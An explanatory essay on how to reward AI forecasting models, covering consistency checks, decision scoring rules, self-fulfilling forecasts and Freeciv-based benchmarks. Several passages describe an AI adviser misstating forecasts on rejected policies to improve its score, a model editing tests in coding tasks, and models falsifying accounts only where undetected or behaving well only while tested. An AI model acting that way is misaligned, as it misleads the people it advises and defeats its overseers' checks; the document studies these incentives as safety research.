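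Making a model's forecasts consistent may improve their accuracy only slightly. Suppose its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1 + e. Subtracting e/2 from each makes them consistent and improves their average Brier score by e²/4, whether or not the event happens. For forecasts of 60% and 50%, e is 0.1 and the improvement is only 0.0025. The correction removes only the error that makes the two forecasts contradict each other, which may be a small part of the total error.

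### Perfectly consistent and wrong

A set of forecasts can pass every check and still be badly wrong. Take a model that forecasts whether a legislature will adopt a tax credit and whether business investment will rise:

| Statement | Forecast | Brier score if neither happens |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature adopts the credit | 80% | 0.64 |
| Investment rises | 82% | 0.67 |
| Both | 72% | 0.52 |
| At least one | 90% | 0.81 |

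The model also gives investment a 90% chance of rising if the credit passes and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The forecasts are all consistent. For example, the chance that the credit passes and investment rises is 80% × 90% = 72%, and the overall chance that investment rises is 72% + 20% × 50% = 82%. But if the legislature rejects the credit and investment falls, the average Brier score is 0.66, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. A contradictory forecaster who gave the credit a 20% chance of passing and a 70% chance of failing would have scored 0.04 and 0.09.

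One wrong forecast could be bad luck, but a model can be wrong on every question while its forecasts remain consistent with each other. It could describe a single future in detail, then assign 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. If a developer rewarded only consistency, this model would get a perfect score, and so would one that described the opposite future.

Checks across time have the same problem. The expected evidence check uses much the same rule as recursive forecasting, but it has no final outcome to correct a forecast that stays wrong from month to month.

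A consistency reward is safer as a small addition to a reward based on outcomes. A developer could train on short-term questions that resolve and add a penalty for contradictions among the long-term ones. The penalty would not favour persuasive arguments, because it depends only on the stated probabilities. It could also carry information from short-term questions to long-term ones when they are logically connected. If a party must win an election in 2027 to pass a tax credit in 2028, a well-founded 30% forecast for the election caps the forecast for the credit at 30%. But any forecast for the credit from 0% to 30% would avoid the penalty, so the model could still choose the most plausible number in that range.

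## Policy predictions and forecasts that change their own outcome

A government that adopts one policy never finds out what the alternative would have done. However long trainers wait, they will have no outcome with which to reward or penalise a forecast about the rejected policy. An adviser can therefore mislead a government about rejected options without harming the adviser's own record. Forecasts can also change the events they describe, in which case even a reward based on the real outcome may favour the wrong forecast.

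### Two policies and one outcome

Suppose a government wants business investment to rise by at least 2% in three years and is choosing between a tax credit and direct grants. An AI adviser favours the credit, and the government adopts whichever policy has the higher forecast.

| Policy | Chance of success the evidence supports | Adviser's forecast | What happens to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
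| Tax credit | 20% | 25% | The developer scores it after three years |
| Grants | 50% | 10% | Nobody can ever score it |

The government adopts the credit, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1625. Honest forecasts would have led the government to choose the grants, for an expected score of 0.25. The adviser therefore gets a better score by cutting the chance of success from 50% to 20%, because a policy that will probably fail is easier to predict than one with even odds. Overstating the credit's chances adds a penalty of 0.0025 and understating the grants' chances adds none, so the adviser has reason to put most of the distortion into the grants forecast, which nobody can check.

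Training on past policies removes the model's influence over the choice, but the rejected options still have no outcomes. A developer who wants to reward forecasts about them has to rely on a judge's opinion, which brings back approval gaming.

Markets have the same weakness. In the decision markets that Hanson proposed in 1999, people trade on what would happen under each option, the decision maker acts on the prices, and the organiser cancels trades on the rejected options. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The last trader believes that wind has a 2/5 chance of making a profit and solar 1/3. The market's forecast is the same for wind but 2/3 for solar. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing. If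 she also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for her correction.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast, P(Y | X), estimates how likely outcome Y is in the cases where policy X comes about. A causal forecast, P(Y | do(X)), estimates how likely Y is if someone imposes X and changes nothing else. A government choosing a policy usually needs the causal forecast, but ordinary events resolve only the conditional one.

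Srinivasan and colleagues point out that deaths may be higher where a government adopts a health measure even if the measure works, because it may be politically possible only when deaths are already high. Here is a version with invented numbers, in deaths per 100,000 people:

| Outbreak | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10 | 8 |
| Mild | 2 | 1.6 |

If governments adopt the measure only in severe outbreaks, the accurate conditional forecasts are 8 deaths with it and 2 without it. The measure appears to quadruple deaths, although it cuts them by a fifth. A model trained on real outcomes would get the highest reward for forecasting 8 and 2, and a government that took those forecasts as advice would abandon a measure that saves lives.

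The usual remedy is to compare similar cases, here by forecasting severe and mild outbreaks separately. Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute see a causal forecast as a combination of many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, though no study has measured how well it works. The method also depends on choosing the right circumstances and having enough past cases. If no government has used the measure in a mild outbreak, there are no past outcomes from which to derive the figure of 1.6.

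### A lottery between policies

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem in the solar and wind example is general. If the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest advice from a single forecaster. Chen and colleagues then showed that a forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

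The payment comes from a decision scoring rule, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes as a function of the forecasts, the decision and the outcome. The rule can divide an option's score by its chance of being chosen, to make up for how rarely the option is tested. Suppose the government adopts the policy with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The adviser's forecast for the grants then has a 1% chance of being scored, but its score is multiplied by 100. Saying 10% instead of 50% therefore adds 0.01 × 100 × 0.4² = 0.16 to the expected penalty, the same as if the government always tested the grants.

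With honest forecasts, the government would adopt the worse policy once in a hundred decisions, which lowers the average chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points. Keeping the promise to follow the lottery is harder. If the lottery picks the tax credit, ministers have to introduce it and tell voters that they expected the grants to work better. An adviser who thinks they would quietly draw again has no reason to be honest. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people often can't commit to choosing a sufficiently bad option at random, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. In the example, dividing by 1% makes the penalty on an honest 20% forecast 12 times as noisy, so measuring it with the same precision takes 144 times as many decisions.

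Because the lottery chooses the policy without regard to circumstances, comparing the randomly chosen cases also shows the policy's causal effect, as in a drug trial. A government could get much of this benefit by introducing the credit in randomly chosen regions, but it can't do the same with an interest rate or a treaty.

Other designs avoid the lottery. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can ask one expert for a recommendation and pay the expert according to the result, although this requires a way to measure how good each result is. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of observable stand-ins for each option's consequences.

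Hudson's solution uses two advisers and scores each on its own forecast score minus the other's. Suppose one adviser honestly forecasts 50% for the grants and the other says 10%. The government uses the higher forecast for each policy, so it adopts the grants, and the adviser who said 10% expects to lose by 0.16 points. Steering the government towards a more predictable policy no longer helps, since it improves both advisers' scores equally. Hudson proves that the government then gets honest forecasts for the best option and can always choose it. The main proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities, and the experiments used only a toy environment. Two copies of one model could also share a mistaken belief about the grants, and then neither would lose points to the other.

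### Replaying history in Freeciv

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in late 2025 that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models did not seem to fully understand conditions. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and think that AI is still behind top superforecasters on such questions. In November 2026, they expected a better measurement within a few months.

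Researchers are using Freeciv, a free strategy game in the style of *Civilization* in which nations build cities, develop technology and fight. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, then compare the result with the unchanged game. With a real policy, they can never observe both outcomes.

*ForecastBench-Sim* reports two small trials of this method. One switched a nation's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. On average, telling any of nine models about the change brought its forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game. However, in a check with Claude Opus 4.5, the model's Brier score was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a meaningless condition and 0.360 when it was told of the switch to a republic. The model clearly responded to the condition's content, but its forecasts got much worse. The paper presents these trials as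 demonstrations, not a full test.

A much larger test came in October 2026. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, made eleven kinds of changes to saved games from 475 simulated worlds and asked eleven models to predict the effects. They scored the predicted sizes with

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 100 gold and the model predicts 250, the score is 1 − 150/100 = −0.5.

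| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts (0 = continuing the trend) | Direction of effects (0 = chance) | Size of effects (0 = predicting none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a game manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

In the main setting, ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all eleven would have scored better on size by predicting no effect. They mostly predicted effects that were too large. Their forecasts moved about as much for harmless dummy changes as for real ones, and even when a model got the direction right, it often predicted more than twice the real effect. A judge who checked only whether the direction made sense would miss this error. GLM-5.3's results also show that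 the best ordinary forecaster isn't necessarily the best at predicting a change's effect.

The manual helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal, as did having the model write a small simulation of the game and run it 50 times. No such manual exists for a national economy. Developers could use Freeciv to reward forecasts about rejected options within minutes, but it is unclear whether the skill would carry over to real policies. Li and colleagues found that models' overall scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with their results in real-world forecasting contests. However, each comparison covered only four to six models, and those contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, not of what a policy would change.

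### Forecasts that make themselves true

Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will stay cautious over the next six months. The model predicts a race. Each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast comes true largely because the companies read it.

The proof that proper scoring rules reward honesty assumes that forecasts have no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without it. In one example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast p of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run then becomes

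f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. This example has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The formula also gives the expected Brier score of any other forecast:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
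| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% are both honest and have the same expected score, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it. A forecast of 100% scores best, but it exaggerates the danger and brings on the run. This is because the Brier score is better on average when outcomes are more predictable, and this forecaster can make the outcome more predictable.

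Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. Special scoring rules can keep the error small for yes-or-no questions, but only by rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. No scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more possible outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster.

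Whether training teaches a model to steer events with its forecasts depends on the method. In retrospective training the event is already over, so no forecast can affect it. Live training is safer if each update treats the outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, such updates lead to a fixed point without selecting for the one with the best score. The starting forecast can affect which fixed point is reached. In the bank example, forecasts that start above 60% drift up to 90%, and those that start below 60% drift down to 10%. Hudson warns that the incentive to steer events can return if developers select the models with the best records, or if a model learns to choose its forecasts by their expected scores.

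### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

One remedy is to reward the model only when its forecast can't influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding a small random share of the forecasts from everyone. An automatic system later scores the hidden forecasts and gives no reward for the ones people read. The model doesn't know which forecasts will be hidden, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

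This method reduces the amount of training data. If the system hides 1% of forecasts, the developer needs 100 questions for each reward, and somebody has to go without the forecast each time one is hidden. Policy questions are harder still, because the government has to try the policy without seeing the forecast. If it doesn't try the policy, the hidden forecast has no outcome to be scored against.

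The answers also predict what would happen if nobody read them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after the network forecast 6. During training, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

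In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to forecasts that assume nobody will read them, because people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. He also worries about letting the AI choose among several self-fulfilling answers, so he proposes a fixed rule that reports a range. For simple questions, and under an assumption about how people react, the range runs from the probability without any forecast to the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting it. If the chance of a bank run were 20% without a forecast and the corrections settled at 10%, the answer would be 10% to 20%. The rule leaves the AI no choice of answer, but ranges are hard to reward with a proper scoring rule, and a government might find them too wide to act on.

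If a forecast affects events only through one government's decision, the developer can instead ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. Hudson points out that this removes the original feedback, although it brings back the problem of the rejected policies. This method would be hard to apply to a bank run, where thousands of depositors decide separately.

### When the official answer is wrong

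A reward based on outcomes rewards matching the recorded answer, which can be wrong. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them a few months later. An expert checked 100 of the resolutions and found that two had the wrong answer and two should have had no answer. One question failed because a US government shutdown had stopped collection of the data needed to resolve it.

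Questions written by people also fail. Bosse and colleagues report that organisers have had to cancel about 8% of questions on Metaculus, compared with an estimated 4% of the paper's own questions. They add that even professionally written questions often lead to disputes over the answer. A question about the effect of a tax credit is open to such a dispute.

Errors in the record change which forecast earns the best reward. Suppose an event has a 2% chance and the resolver gets 5% of the answers wrong at random. The chance of a recorded "yes" is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%, so the model earns the best reward on average by forecasting 6.8% instead of 2%. Consistent errors are easier to exploit than random ones. Bosse and colleagues found that one of their resolving agents tended to accept search-result snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. A forecaster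 trained on that agent's answers could learn to predict what the snippets will contain.

If a model can also act, it may be able to change the measurement itself. The version of gpt-oss-120b that edited the tests in its coding tasks is a small example from training. Advice alone can have a similar effect if people follow it. Arun gives the example of a model asked to forecast which method will best detect misbehaving AI systems. If the developers judge the methods by testing them on practice models, the forecaster has reason to recommend the one that will do best on those models, even if it misses real misbehaviour.

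### Whether to reward long-run results at all

Some AI safety researchers argue that rewarding long-run results could be more dangerous than rewarding approval. Suppose an AI runs part of a business. A judge who reviews its decisions in advance can reject a plan that looks harmful or that nobody understands. But if the reward is profit two years later, training reinforces whatever raises the reported profit, which could include hiding complaints or falsifying the accounts.

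Penalising such tampering when it is discovered might make matters worse. The model could learn not to falsify accounts, or it could learn to falsify them only in ways that nobody will discover, which requires planning well beyond the original task. Selecting models that aren't caught cheating could also favour those with long-term aims. If 95 of 100 models pursue only their next reward and five have long-term aims, the 95 may cheat whenever that increases their reward and get caught, while the five behave well for as long as they are being tested.

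The main reply is that this kind of cheating would hurt the companies themselves, as dishonest employees do, so they have good reason to find the cause. Even a very capable system would struggle to hide every consequence of its tampering. Those who make the original argument answer that retraining may stop the visible failures and so remove the pressure to investigate further. Competition could also favour companies that accept this quick fix. No direct evidence settles the question, because nobody has trained a model on the results of its actions over several years and then looked for hidden tampering.

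The argument is strongest for systems that act and weakest for forecasts of past events. Rewarding a model for investment growth gives it an incentive to push up the official figure, but a model rewarded for predicting last year's growth can't change it. Published forecasts and policy advice fall between these cases because they can influence the outcome through the people who read them. Rewarding approval is also risky here, since a judge can approve a harmful recommendation as easily as a bad forecast. The simulated customers in Liang and colleagues' shop, for example, rewarded harmful recommendations.
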